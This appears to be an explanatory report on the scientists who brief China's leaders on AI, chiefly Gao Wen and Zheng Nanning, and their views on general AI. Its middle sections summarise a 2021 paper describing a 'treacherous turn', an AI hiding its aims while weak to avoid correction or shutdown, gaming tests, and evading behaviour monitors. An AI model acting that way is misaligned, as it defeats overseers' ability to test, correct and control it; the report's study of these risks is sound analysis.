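# The scientists who brief China's top leaders on AI, and what they believe about general intelligence

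## Who lectures and advises China's leaders on AI

A small group of scientists and policy scholars briefs China's top leaders on artificial intelligence (AI). Some have lectured the Politburo, the about two dozen officials who lead the Communist Party. Others have lectured the legislature or the cabinet, sit on expert committees, or submit proposals at Beijing's annual political meetings in March. Most have published for decades, and several have written about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual tasks a person can. They disagree about whether AGI is possible, how engineers might reach it and how dangerous it would be.

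The leaders' own beliefs about AGI are not public. Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, came close to the subject in his keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (Xi, 2026). He asked how people should get along with machines once machines begin to think. He asked three other questions alongside it, about safety when algorithms take part in decisions, governance that lags behind technology, and the gap between those who benefit from AI and those who don't. The question about thinking machines does not commit him to a view on whether or when machines will match people.

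An adviser's paper is good evidence of what the adviser thinks. Inferring a leader's beliefs from it requires assuming that the adviser told the leader the same thing and that the leader accepted it. Even if the two agree, the leader may already have held the view and sought an adviser who shared it.

### The Politburo and the other audiences

Every month or two the Politburo holds a collective study session, a meeting on a single subject. An expert usually gives a lecture and makes policy suggestions, the members discuss them, and Xi gives a speech. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University describes this format in the notes to its translation *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The party newspaper's website keeps a running list of sessions, People's Daily Online's *二十届中央政治局集体学习*, with 24 entries from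 October 2022 to April 2026. In four of them the members only spoke to one another, and several of the lecturers at the others were officials of party departments or the army. CSET's claim that the Politburo always invites at least one expert from a university or think tank is therefore slightly too strong.

Learning may not be the sessions' main purpose either. The scholar Yiyi Lu wrote in 2007 that they also serve to signal to lower officials, build consensus among the leaders, help carry out policy and improve the leaders' image. The translation project DigiChina quotes Lu in *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018), its introduction to the first session on AI. If Lu is right, holding a session on AI is decent evidence that the leadership wanted officials to take AI seriously, but much weaker evidence that the lecturer told the members anything they had not already decided.

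The only public record of a session is usually the readout, the official report by the state news agency Xinhua. Nearly all of a readout is Xi's speech, and the lecturer gets one sentence. In April 2025, in CSET's translation, Xinhua reported that Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University had lectured and put forward suggestions for work, and that the members had listened studiously and held a discussion. It did not report what Zheng said. Xinhua used almost the same wording for Gao Wen of Peking University in 2018 and for Yu Xiaohui in January 2026, in the readout that the Washington think tank CSIS translated as *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026). The introductions have also become shorter. Xinhua introduced Gao as a professor and an academician, and Yu only as a comrade from his institute.

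"Academician" is China's highest scientific title. It is held by elected members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which also runs a large network of research institutes, and the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which is mainly an honorary and advisory body. Gao and Zheng belong to the engineering academy. The title brings prestige and a standing invitation to advise the state, but it is weak evidence that the holder works on the kind of AI now at issue.

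The National People's Congress (NPC), China's national legislature, meets in full once a year. Its Standing Committee passes most laws in between and hears its own lectures. The annual NPC meeting overlaps with that of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), an advisory body that cannot make laws, and the two meetings are together called the Two Sessions. In 2026, the CPPCC met from 4 to 11 March and the NPC from 5 to 12 March, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *2026年全国两会精神专题学习* (2026). Many scientists are members of one body or the other and submit proposals at the meetings.

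Since April 2023, the State Council, China's cabinet, has held study sessions under Premier Li Qiang that resemble the Politburo's. Xinhua reported that at the first session, the head of a state economic research institute lectured, two vice-premiers and a state councillor gave talks, and then Li spoke.

### Chinese words for general AI

The usual Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). Its first two characters mean "general-purpose", so the phrase can refer either to a machine as capable as a person in every area or to an AI system that handles many kinds of task, as any large chatbot does. A translator into English has to choose between these meanings, and may wrongly add or omit a speaker's belief in AGI.

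Zhou Bowen, head of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, spoke in March 2026 at the China Development Forum, a yearly meeting in Beijing. According to the organisers' summary, the China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能产业化应用专题研讨会* (2026), the talk was about innovation driven by 通用人工智能, which could mean "AGI" or "general-purpose AI". "AGI" would suggest that Zhou was telling an audience of executives that human-level AI is already driving the economy. The trends Zhou listed were more modest and fit "general-purpose AI" quite well: general and specialised abilities are merging, AI is moving from answering test questions to getting things done, and scientific discovery is both its best use and its ultimate test. But Zhou also called for AI to iterate on itself faster and predicted a new explosion in what it can do, so "AGI" can't be ruled out. The summary is too short to settle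 which translation is right.

In March 2023 Zhu Songchun, a computer scientist at Peking University and then a CPPCC member, urged the state to raise 通用人工智能 to the level of "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. The proposal appears in Peking University's *“数字与人文”领域建设工作简报* (2023). The comparison suggests that Zhu meant more than versatile software, so translating the term as "general-purpose AI" would understate what he was asking for.

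An older term, 强人工智能 (*qiang rengong zhineng*), means "strong AI". It refers to human-level AI and often implies consciousness as well, although some authors use it simply to translate AGI. A scientist who writes that strong AI is impossible may mean only that no machine will ever have experiences, and may still expect machines to outdo people at nearly every job. In that case, translating the statement as "AGI is impossible" would turn a claim about consciousness into a forecast about capability. Superintelligence, a separate term, means AI that far exceeds people in nearly every intellectual ability.

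None of these terms appears in the English translations of the two Politburo readouts on AI. In them, Xi refers only to "AI" or "new generation" AI, the label used in the state's 2017 development plan. The label does not imply anything about whether machines will reach human-level intelligence.

### The known lectures

The table covers lectures on AI to the central leadership, cabinet and legislature, plus two on related subjects, the digital economy and "future industries".

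| Date | Audience | Lecturer | Field and employer | Subject | Is the text public? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 October 2018 | Politburo | Gao Wen | Video coding and computer vision; Peking University | State and trends of AI | No |
| 2018 | NPC Standing Committee | Tan Tieniu | Computer vision and pattern recognition; Chinese Academy of Sciences | AI innovation and its social impact | Yes |
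| 21 August 2023 | State Council | Not named in Xinhua's English report | – | Digital economy | No |
| April 2024 | NPC Standing Committee | Sun Ninghui | Computer architecture; Institute of Computing Technology, Chinese Academy of Sciences | AI and intelligent computing | Yes |
| 25 April 2025 | Politburo | Zheng Nanning | Computer vision and pattern recognition; Xi'an Jiaotong University | Development and supervision of AI | No |
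| 30 January 2026 | Politburo | Yu Xiaohui | Telecommunications and industrial policy; China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Future industries | No |
| 11 February 2026 | State Council | Zhou Bowen | Language processing and large models; Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | AI development | No |

Every lecturer whose name is known works for a university, a state institute or a state-backed laboratory, although companies build most of China's leading models. The Politburo's two lecturers on AI itself made their names in research on images and video, well before large language models brought AGI into the headlines. They may still be well informed about today's systems, but neither spent most of their career on language models.

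The Politburo has devoted few sessions to AI. According to CSET, the only one before April 2025 was in October 2018. In the year after the April session, the Politburo studied party discipline, religion, online content, future industries and disaster relief, according to the list from People's Daily Online. Shi Jianzhong, a law professor, lectured on online content in November 2025.

Yu's lecture is a borderline case because the readout, in CSIS's translation, does not mention AI. The lecture belongs in the table because the party's proposals for the 2026–2030 plan count "embodied" AI (AI in robots and other physical machines) among the industries of the future, and Yu's institute does much of the government's research on AI policy. How much Yu said about AI is unknown.

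The record is thinner after April 2026. The 27th session, on 30 July, was about modernising the armed forces, and Sun Zheng of the Central Military Commission's strategic planning office gave the lecture, according to Xinhua's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调 强化政治引领 深化创新发展 高质量推进国防和军队现代化* (2026). Xi's speech there mentioned AI as a military technology. The 26th session took place between late April and the end of July, and its subject is less clear. In September a picture feature from state radio, China National Radio's *看图学习·向新之翼丨中央政治局集体学习 聚焦过哪些前沿科创领域？* (2026), named basic research, AI and quantum technology as frontier sciences that this Politburo has studied. The list up to April has no session on quantum technology. The 26th may have been on that subject, or the feature may have been referring to the session on future industries. There may also have been another session on AI, either as the 26th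 or after July. The list also omits the 13th session, in spring 2024, but that one was not on AI if CSET is right about the gap.

The State Council's sessions get less attention than the Politburo's, but some of the same people attend both. Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026) reports that Li Qiang chaired the February 2026 session on AI and that Vice-Premiers Ding Xuexiang and Zhang Guoqing joined the discussion. All three are Politburo members, and Li and Ding belong to its Standing Committee, the seven-man inner circle. So Zhou Bowen briefed a fair part of the top leadership, although he has never appeared on the Politburo's own list. Xinhua's *Chinese premier stresses faster development of digital economy* (2023) covers the earlier session, which was about bringing digital technology into manufacturing, services and farming and is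 of little use for judging views on AGI.

Only the two lectures to the NPC Standing Committee are public. *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018) provides an English version of the first. *China's top lawmakers had a lecture on AI*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs (2024), reports that the NPC put the full text of the second, by Sun Ninghui, on its website on 30 April 2024, days after he gave it. Of the audiences for these lectures, the committee has the least say over AI strategy, because it makes law within a policy that the party leadership sets. The only substitute for the lectures by Gao, Zheng and Yu is what they have written or said elsewhere. The NPC texts show how scientists of similar standing talk to politicians, which can differ from how they talk to colleagues, though a speaker who expects publication may be more guarded than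 one behind closed doors.

### Degrees of access

The lecturers have the best-documented access. Gao, Zheng and Yu addressed the whole Politburo with Xi in the chair, Zhou addressed the premier and his deputies, and Tan and Sun addressed senior legislators. But each was a single occasion, and what it can prove depends heavily on how officials choose the speakers and prepare the lectures, a process that starts long before the lecture itself.

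The next group is members of standing expert committees, who may never meet Xi but work with ministries for years and comment on documents that become policy. Gao belongs to this group too. According to DigiChina, he sat on the New Generation AI Strategic Advisory Committee, which the government set up in 2018 to help carry out its AI plan. Another national committee deals with AI governance, and some of its members have written much more about long-term danger than the Politburo's lecturers have. Serving on such a committee for years quite possibly shapes policy more than giving one lecture to the Politburo.

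Delegates such as Zhu Songchun submit proposals through a formal channel at the Two Sessions, but the channel is crowded. The two bodies have around 5,000 members, who submit thousands of proposals a year. A proposal reliably shows what its author wants the state to do, but it is poor evidence that any leader has read it.

The last group is prominent scientists whom leaders occasionally invite. Their access is irregular, but it can briefly be closer than any delegate's. On 30 April 2026 Xi held a symposium on basic research in Shanghai, with Ding Xuexiang presiding and Cai Qi, another member of the Politburo Standing Committee, present. Xinhua's report, available in Xiamen University Tan Kah Kee College's *理论学习资料汇编* (2026), lists eight speakers before Xi. Four were senior officials, including the ministers of science and education. One of the other four was Qiao Yu, an AI researcher from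 Pujiang Laboratory who has also been a leading scientist at Zhou Bowen's laboratory in Shanghai. Within three months, two scientists with ties to the same laboratory had spoken to top leaders, one to the premier and the other to Xi.

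## Gao Wen: general AI as a future danger, computing power as the present task

Gao Wen gave the Politburo its first lecture on AI in October 2018. In 2021 he was one of seven authors who warned that a runaway general AI would by default be a catastrophe. In his best-documented statements since 2025, he has talked mainly about how China can get enough computing power from chips it makes itself.

Gao's field is video coding, which means compressing video so that it takes up less storage and bandwidth. From 2002 he led the working group that wrote AVS, China's own family of video-compression standards. He became a professor and then a dean at Peking University, and he directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state research institute that opened in Shenzhen in 2018 and runs large computers for AI. Matt Sheehan (2024) described him in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* as influential in both technical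 and political circles and a member of several high-level advisory bodies.

Gao has never set out his whole position in one place, but the strongest version that can be pieced together from his texts is roughly as follows. Machines with general intelligence are possible, and one that could improve itself might escape human control, so researchers should study the danger long before it arrives. But such machines are still far off, while AI is already becoming the technology on which national wealth and power depend. A country without its own chips and computers can't build advanced AI or have much say over the rules for it, so the state should put its effort now into computing power. This position is coherent if there is plenty of time before general AI arrives, but if there isn't, the computers Gao wants to build may bring the danger closer.

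### The 2021 paper

The warning about AGI comes from *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), a seven-page paper by Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai, Duan Peiqi and colleagues in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The Chinese title uses 强人工智能, "strong AI", for what the English title calls "Artificial General Intelligence". The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, and the paper covers both hackers and machines that turn against their makers.

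They define AGI as the ability of one set of systems to handle many kinds of intelligent behaviour, whereas narrow AI needs a separate system for each. They write that, in cognitive theory, AGI also has consciousness, values and a worldview, may have something like biological instincts, and could become a "machine with a soul". It need not look human or reason as people do.

This definition is much more demanding than the usual one, which concerns only what a machine can do. The difference matters because the paper ties the worst dangers to consciousness.

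They also doubt that engineers can reach AGI just by improving narrow AI, and favour an approach based on the brain. They suggest that within about 20 years, scientists might analyse human and animal brains in enough detail to design new neural networks from them. These networks could run on a "neurocomputer", a machine whose parts signal to one another in spikes, as nerve cells do.

The paper reports four Chinese scientists' opinions on whether anyone should try to build AGI. Zhang Bo thinks that the basic methods of existing AI are flawed and that true AI is very far off. Xu Zongben expects autonomous intelligence to take several decades because the underlying problems are still mathematical. Zhou Zhihua holds that mainstream academics are not aiming for AGI and advises against working on it. Huang Tiejun of Peking University, one of the paper's seven authors, argues that humanity can't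 stay satisfied with weak AI and that nothing can halt the evolution of intelligence. The paper endorses none of these views. It concludes that AGI research brings both risks and opportunities, and that researchers therefore need safeguards and codes of conduct.

They are blunter about their own country, writing that China is behind the international frontier in AGI security research and that its universities and companies focus more on developing AI than on the value of making it secure. For comparison, they cite OpenAI's 2016 analysis of safety problems, an American national commission and a European expert group. This was a fairly pointed complaint for an official academy's journal to print in 2021.

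#### Where the danger comes from

One source of risk is that people can't explain what a model does. The paper gives the example of a machine that diagnoses patients. If doctors don't know which factors it weighed, they can judge it only by its success rate, and they can't rule out that something irrelevant is influencing its aims. A neurocomputer would have the same problem, because nobody would know whether noise in its spikes had changed the answer.

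Unreliable algorithms and hardware are another source of danger, and the paper's examples are ordinary engineering failures. A European rocket was lost because its software produced a number too long for the hardware to hold. According to the paper, a wrong assumption in trading software led to losses of over a trillion dollars in the Wall Street "flash crash". Prices recovered most of the fall within the hour. The paper also predicts that hackers will attack AGI once it is widely used. These risks apply to any complicated software, so they are hardly specific to general intelligence.

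The third source, uncontrollable consciousness, sets AGI apart. People can control the first version of an intelligent agent, but an AGI that develops itself could write its own rules of evolution, probably much more efficiently than people could. Each version would be better at making the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement, until the system was far beyond human understanding. The paper adds that conscious machines could pool what they know, and that nobody has settled whether such a machine would be a legal person or property.

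The argument about self-improvement doesn't require consciousness. A program with no experiences could still rewrite its own code and pursue a goal that its makers didn't intend. The newsletter Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that the paper uses the word "consciousness" in at least two ways. In one place it seems to mean the mental structure that lets people learn quickly from few examples, and elsewhere something closer to a machine's awareness of its situation and its capacity to scheme. The argument holds up reasonably well with the second meaning, which has little to do with subjective experience.

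#### Capability, motivation and behaviour

The paper proposes assessing an AGI's risk by its capability, motivation and behaviour. It gives no measurements or thresholds for these that a regulator could apply.

To describe capability, they borrow an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which human skills form a landscape. Higher ground stands for tasks that are harder for computers, and a rising sea covers what computers can already do. They place the critical point where the water reaches the design of AI. People control how algorithms develop until then, but afterward computers replace people in AI research, and no one can permanently guarantee that the algorithms computers write are reliable.

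The paper's discussion of motivation is mostly about what people will do with AI: whether they can avoid a harmful arms race, control AI weapons and stop AI's benefits from widening inequality. It also covers the machine's own motives. According to the paper, an AI that people can still control is no cause for worry, but once it surpasses people in every ability and is conscious, it becomes hard to judge whether it will go on obeying. The paper calls this the "treacherous turn", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

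Bostrom argues that if an AI had aims its makers would object to, and was clever enough to know this, it would behave well while it was weak, because revealing those aims would get it corrected or switched off. Once it was strong enough that nobody could stop it, it would act on them. The change would look sudden from outside, even though its aims had stayed the same.

In discussing behaviour, the paper treats AGI as a "principal-agent" problem, economists' term for the difficulty of getting someone to act in your interest when you can't see everything they do. An AGI could adapt its strategy to whoever is watching, so its conduct in early tests can't support rational inferences about its later reliability. In the paper's words, "behaviorist methods may fail".

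A small calculation, which is not theirs, shows how bad this could be. Let *p* be the chance, before any test, that a system is hostile. Let *a* be the chance that a hostile system passes the test, and *b* the chance that a harmless one does. By Bayes' rule, after a pass:

P(hostile | pass) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

If a hostile system can recognise the test and fake its answers, *a* equals *b*, and the result is *p*. A system that had a 10% chance of being hostile still has a 10% chance after passing a thousand tests. If a hostile system instead failed each test half the time, and a harmless one always passed, passing ten independent tests would cut the chance to about one in 9,000. So the value of testing depends almost entirely on whether the machine can tell when it is being tested.

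The paper's reassurance about weak AI is hard to reconcile with the idea it takes from Bostrom, that an AI may hide its aims while it is weak. If so, people should worry during that period, because that is when the AI learns what they look for and when they could still correct it.

#### The proposed defences

The authors' first remedy for misleading behaviour is to look inside the machine. They want mathematicians to explain why deep learning works, and designers to base AGI on findings from neuroscience. They also recommend "meta-learning", in which a system learns how to learn and so doesn't start each task from scratch. They think this could make models easier to interpret and help AGI develop a human-like consciousness. The second aim is odd in a list of defences, since a few pages earlier they treated consciousness as the gravest danger. Logogram also doubts the claim about interpretability,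 because a general learning mechanism may be more abstract than a set of specialised ones, and so harder to understand.

The next proposal divides the machine into two networks, one that holds values and a second that chooses actions under its guidance. The paper acknowledges that constraining the value network's reasoning would be extremely difficult, so programmers would write explicit rules into the action network to block wrong acts one at a time. A separate monitor would compare the running system's behaviour over time with what people expect, and interrupt the system when the two diverge. The monitor also depends on behaviour, but it is less exposed to the treacherous turn than early testing is, because it has to detect a harmful act only when it happens, not predict it years ahead. It would fail against a system clever enough to do harm through steps that each look harmless.

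They also ask for common standards for model designs, training methods, datasets and security. Most of the benefits they describe are in engineering: models that run on different machines, chips that can speed up shared components, and results that others can reproduce.

Once AGI is in use, the first dangers to deal with, according to the paper, are those that people cause, such as deepfakes, careless design and faulty components from outside suppliers. For the machine's own motives, the paper again draws on Bostrom and describes four methods. Programmers could write rules or goals into the machine. They could give it modest ambitions, so that it limits itself. They could start from an agent with acceptable motives and make it more intelligent. Or they could specify a procedure by which the AI works out the right norms itself. The paper acknowledges some of the difficulties. Rules would have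 to define "harm" and "human" correctly at the first attempt. A machine told to make people smile might do it by stimulating their facial muscles. And motives that were acceptable at the start may not survive a large increase in intelligence.

Their last technical idea is to load human values into the machine. They say a feasible way to do this is with evolutionary algorithms, which generate rules at random and keep those that score well. But shortly afterwards they write that reproducing the evolution of human values would be extremely difficult and would require simulating an entire brain on a computer. Logogram reasonably describes the whole passage as closer to a ramble of related thoughts than to a research plan.

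The paper ends with its best-known claim, that if AI reaches a certain level and an intelligence explosion follows, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic". "Default" means what happens if nobody prepares, and the paper recommends preparing by setting the right starting conditions for what it calls a controlled intelligence explosion. It also recommends that AGI serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative, which rules out much of the learning recommended earlier. It doesn't propose stopping or slowing research, and it calls for more international cooperation on AGI and more trained people to work on it.

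### How far the paper speaks for Gao

Gao's name is the last of seven on the paper. In the sciences, last place usually goes to the senior researcher, who may have set the direction and checked the result without writing much of it. Sheehan notes that the arguments weren't new and that the paper drew attention because of Gao's standing.

The paper resembles Huang Tiejun's work more than Gao's. Four of its 23 references are to works by Huang, including one on neurocomputers as a route to AGI and a 2015 article on whether people could build a "super brain", and none are to works by Gao. Of the four opinions on AGI research, only Huang's favours pressing ahead. According to Logogram, Huang had by then been writing about superhuman machines for years, with much the same interest in copying the brain. Gao may have contributed more to the section on technical standards, since he spent years writing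 standards for video, but that is only a guess.

The paper came out of a consulting project of the engineering academy, number 2019-ZD-01. Such projects are one way the academy advises the government. The project's title includes two aims, the security of new-generation AI and development that is 自主可控 (*zizhu kekong*), "independent and controllable". In Chinese technology policy, this phrase means that China controls the technology without depending on foreign suppliers, not that people control the machine. So the project behind the paper on runaway AI was also about self-reliance, which later became Gao's main theme.

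Because the subject was commissioned, it is weaker evidence of Gao's private worries than one he had chosen freely. Still, a commission on AI security did not require him to predict catastrophe, and Sheehan mentions that he went on to lecture on the topic. The leadership had no settled line on AGI in 2021, and Logogram believes Chinese experts can speak fairly freely about such questions. It is fair to conclude that Gao took the danger seriously enough to put his name to the warning before engineers and officials. It would be a stretch to credit him personally with the definition based on consciousness or the plan for neurocomputers.

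The paper also can't show what Gao told the Politburo, because it appeared two and a half years after his 2018 lecture. He may have raised the danger then, or become interested in it only later.

### The *People's Daily* article

Gao was the sole author of an article in *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, on 24 February 2025. *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* was part of a series on the study of Xi Jinping Thought, and its subtitle is about deeply comprehending Xi's remarks on AI. It opens with Xi's comparison of AI to the lead goose of a flock, because it pulls other technologies along behind it. Gao used the image again the following month, in his role as an NPC deputy, according to a headline on the science news site ScienceNet.

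The intended readers were party members and officials. In May the Beijing Institute of Technology (北京理工大学, 2025) put the article at the top of the optional readings in its monthly political study guide for staff and students. The compulsory readings were nearly all speeches by Xi and reports of his activities.

Gao mentions general AI several times, always as an opportunity. He writes that large models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT and the Chinese system DeepSeek, have marked the beginning of general AI, for which he uses the ambiguous term 通用人工智能. But he also uses the narrower term from the title of the 2021 paper, 强人工智能 (strong AI), and writes that the world is now passing from weak AI to strong AI. He predicts that strong AI will have disruptive effects on everything in the longer term, and that whoever achieves the breakthrough first will hold the dominant position in future development.

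Four years earlier, the paper had warned that strong AI might end in catastrophe, and that only the combined scientific strength of all humanity could make sure it served society. In the newspaper, Gao presents strong AI as a prize for the country that gets there first. He still calls for international cooperation, but by this he means technical standards, exchanges of talent, competitions and help for Chinese companies abroad.

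Gao's view of how to reach general AI also changed. In 2021 he and his co-authors looked to the brain and to neurocomputers. In 2025 he wrote that large models would remain the main direction for the foreseeable future, and he praised the advances that had made them cheaper to train and run.

Gao discusses risk in the last of his six recommendations. He names data security, algorithmic discrimination and privacy, and asks for research into the basic principles of large models and ways to control their risks. He wants development to stay "safe and controllable", and regulation to be flexible enough to leave room for new institutions. He doesn't mention self-improving machines, hidden motives or an intelligence explosion, though he had published on them before.

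### Computing power as the present task

Gao gives far more space to computing power. He calls it a productive force as important as electricity and waterworks, and one of the three core elements of AI (the other two are usually listed as data and algorithms). He writes that China is strong in policy support, data and uses for AI, but faces considerable challenges in theory, computing resources and talent.

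Gao proposes two ways to deal with the shortage. The first is to make better chips in China, including replacements for foreign AI chips and new designs, such as chips that calculate where the data is stored, which saves the time and energy of moving it. The second is to make better use of the machines China already has by connecting them in a single national computing network. A user in one city could then draw on idle machines in another through a national market for computing. The network would build on "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a state programme with eight computing hubs and ten clusters of data centres, which sends work from the crowded east to inland regions with cheaper land and power.

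His laboratory has an obvious stake in both. A note with the article's English translation describes the laboratory as a partner of Huawei, the Chinese maker of the Ascend AI chips. It also says the laboratory is on the US "entity list", which restricts what American companies may sell to it, so Gao could hardly run it on foreign chips even if he preferred them. *PCL*, a page on the unsigned reference site labindex, puts the laboratory's yearly budget at 10 to 12 billion yuan ($1.4 to $1.7 billion), though this is best treated as a rough guess. According to the same site, its Cloud Brain II computer runs at 1,000 petaflops (a billion billion calculations a second) on Ascend chips, and in early 2026 the laboratory began to expand Cloud Brain III towards 16 times that speed. The aim is to train models with more than ten trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what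 it has learned.

If these figures count the low-precision arithmetic usual in AI, the finished Cloud Brain III would match roughly 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. That is a lot for a public laboratory, though far less than the leading American companies have. In July 2026 the *Southern Daily* reported that Cloud Brain had won a first prize in the national awards for scientific and technological progress.

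At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month, Gao described a three-stage plan for the network, starting with gathering the country's computing resources. According to a report carried by the brokerage site Webull, he said that this stage was 70% complete, and that 70% of China's computing resources were now in a single database, updated in real time, which the National Data Administration uses. Knowing where the machines are is much easier than getting them to work together. To train one large model, thousands of chips must exchange results constantly, so long distances between them slow the work. A signal takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre, but only a tiny fraction of that within one building. Distance matters less for jobs that engineers can split into separate pieces, such as answering many users' questions.

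People in the industry share the aim and see some of the same difficulties. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told the *China Securities Journal* (中国证券报, 2026) that China had never had quite enough computing power, but that a network needed much more than computing power. Someone has to match each kind of work to suitable processors and storage, and keep it close enough to its data. Fang Lei of the computing provider Jiuzhang was more optimistic, because fast dedicated lines that could once cost over a million yuan a year now cost 200,000 to 300,000. But Fang thought that customers, who care most about price, should decide how to combine machines from different suppliers. That would leave a central scheduler with less to do than Gao's picture of coordinated national dispatch seems to imply.

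A network also can't create chips that China doesn't have. Tencent's capital spending in 2025 was 79.2 billion yuan, below its target, and its president, Liu Chiping, explained that the company had long been unable to buy the processors it wanted. This supports Gao's case that domestic chips matter, but also suggests that they matter more than the network does.

By September 2026 Gao had extended the idea to science. Speaking by video to the Pujiang Innovation Forum in Shanghai, he called for a national AI base for research that would bring together computing clusters, scientific data and automated laboratories, ScienceNet reported. The base would speed up every step from finding patterns in data to improving experiments. He also asked for more freedom for leading scientists, prizes for solving set challenges, less emphasis on counting papers, and a faster path from the laboratory to the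 factory. In 2021 he and his co-authors had written that the critical point for humanity would come when computers take over research on intelligence. A national system for automating research is a step in that direction, although automating chemistry or biology is not the same as automating research on intelligence. ScienceNet's short report includes nothing about how to keep such a system under control.

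### A change of mind or a change of readers

Gao seems to have changed his mind about the route to general AI, if the 2021 paper ever expressed his own view. The change needs no political explanation, because ChatGPT appeared in between and it would have been strange for the head of an AI laboratory to keep treating large models as outside the main route.

There is less evidence that Gao has changed his mind about how far away AGI is. In 2021 he and his co-authors wrote about brain research over the next 20 years and cited colleagues who expected AGI to take decades. At the World AI Conference in July 2024 he described AGI as a distant possibility, according to Sheehan, while other speakers were calling for effort to shift urgently towards safety. In 2025 he wrote that the transition to strong AI had begun, but he still expected its large effects in the longer term. He may now expect AGI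 somewhat sooner, but he has given no sign that he thinks it is imminent.

Gao has not taken back what he signed in 2021 about the danger in any of these statements, but he has stopped bringing it up. His choice of readers explains much of this. The engineering academy had commissioned a study of security, so he and his colleagues wrote about what could go wrong. *People's Daily* was running a series in praise of Xi's thinking, and contributors to it explain the party's policy, which in early 2025 was to catch up and put AI to use. A warning of catastrophe would have been out of place there, whatever Gao believed. The 2026 talks were about computing and research, and he might not have raised the danger in them anyway.

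Differences in audience can't explain everything, however. Other speakers at the 2024 conference were voicing alarm from the same platform, so Gao could easily have done so too, but he chose to stress how distant AGI was. He most likely regards AGI as a real but remote danger and the shortage of chips as an immediate problem. That would explain why he gave the warning and then stayed silent for so long, without implying that he was insincere, though this is an inference from a handful of texts.

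This position has become harder to hold. In 2021, Gao could believe that AGI needed a new kind of machine modelled on the brain, so more ordinary computing power would do little to bring it closer. By 2025 he was writing that large models are the main road to general AI and that they run on computing power. If both are true, the national network and the Ascend clusters would also help China build the general AI that he and his co-authors warned about. Gao could reply that large models aren't conscious, and that the 2021 argument applied only to machines that are. In these texts, he neither makes that reply nor explains how the two projects fit together.

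## Zheng Nanning: machines that keep people in the loop

Zheng Nanning, who gave the Politburo its second lecture on AI, in April 2025, expects AGI and has said little about the danger of losing control of it. His best-known idea is that machines should work with people, or borrow from the way people think, because machines alone cope badly with situations nobody planned for. He worries less about a shortage of chips, Gao Wen's main concern, than about what machines fail to understand.

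### Career

Zheng works on computer vision, or getting computers to interpret images, and on pattern recognition, the wider problem of sorting data into meaningful categories. He earned his first two degrees at Xi'an Jiaotong University and a doctorate at Keio University in Japan, and later became Xi'an Jiaotong's president. According to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* (2025), he and his former supervisor Xuan Guorong founded the university's Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in 1986, China's first institute devoted to AI. He still directs it, along with a national laboratory for human–machine hybrid-augmented intelligence.

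He also started the Intelligent Vehicle Future Challenge, a self-driving competition nicknamed the "Whampoa Military Academy" of Chinese autonomous driving, after the school that trained many of the country's commanders in the 1920s. According to a 2025 profile in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, Zheng was chief scientist for information science in the 863 Program, a long-running state programme for strategic technology. So he had been advising the state long before he lectured the Politburo.

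Driving is a good field for learning what machines can't do. A self-driving car may handle a million kilometres of ordinary road and still fail when there is a mattress in its lane or a police officer is waving traffic through a red light.

### Hybrid-augmented intelligence

Zheng, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid-augmented intelligence*, start from the long-term goal of making machines learn and think like people. They argue that however intelligent machines become, they can't completely replace people, because human life is uncertain and fragile and many of its problems are open-ended. They therefore want engineers to bring human abilities into AI systems.

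The argument depends on the difference between closed and open problems. In the board game Go, the rules never change and a program can list every legal move, but nobody can list everything that might happen on a road. Some events will therefore be unlike anything in the training data. A system that has learned only from past examples may then act badly, and may not detect that the situation is new.

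The 2017 paper describes two forms of hybrid-augmented intelligence. In the first, a person is always part of the system. The machine handles a case and estimates its confidence in the result. If its confidence is low, or something abnormal happens, it passes the case to a person, who makes the judgement. The system then learns from the person's answer, so it may need less help with similar cases later.

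The second form puts a model of human cognition inside the machine. Zheng and his co-authors especially want the machine to reason intuitively, picking out a few plausible answers without searching through every possible one. They also want it to have causal models, which represent what causes what and not only which things tend to occur together, and memory and knowledge that develop with experience. A driver who sees a ball roll into the street and brakes because a child may follow it uses all three abilities.

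The two forms share a name but differ greatly, because only the first keeps a person involved. A robot with excellent intuition and a good causal model could work with nobody watching. The second form is an attempt to fix the weaknesses that make the first necessary. *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* (2021), a paper on designing AI around its users, took up Zheng's idea as a way to keep AI under human control and recommended combining the two forms. That is a sensible reading of what a safety-minded engineer would want, but the second form can't provide human control by itself.

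An invented example shows how the first form can reduce errors. A machine sorts 1,000 medical scans into healthy and diseased and gets 80 wrong, an error rate of 8%. It makes 20 of those errors on the 800 scans where it is most confident, and 60 on the other 200. The hospital sends those 200 to a doctor, who also finds them hard and gets 20 wrong. The total falls from 80 errors to 40, or 4%, although the doctor has read only a fifth of the scans. If the doctor would have made 50 errors reading all 1,000 alone, the two together do better than either would separately.

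More generally, let *r* be the share of cases that the machine refers. Let *m* be the machine's error rate on those cases, and *h* the person's. Then:

reduction in the overall error rate = *r*(*m* − *h*)

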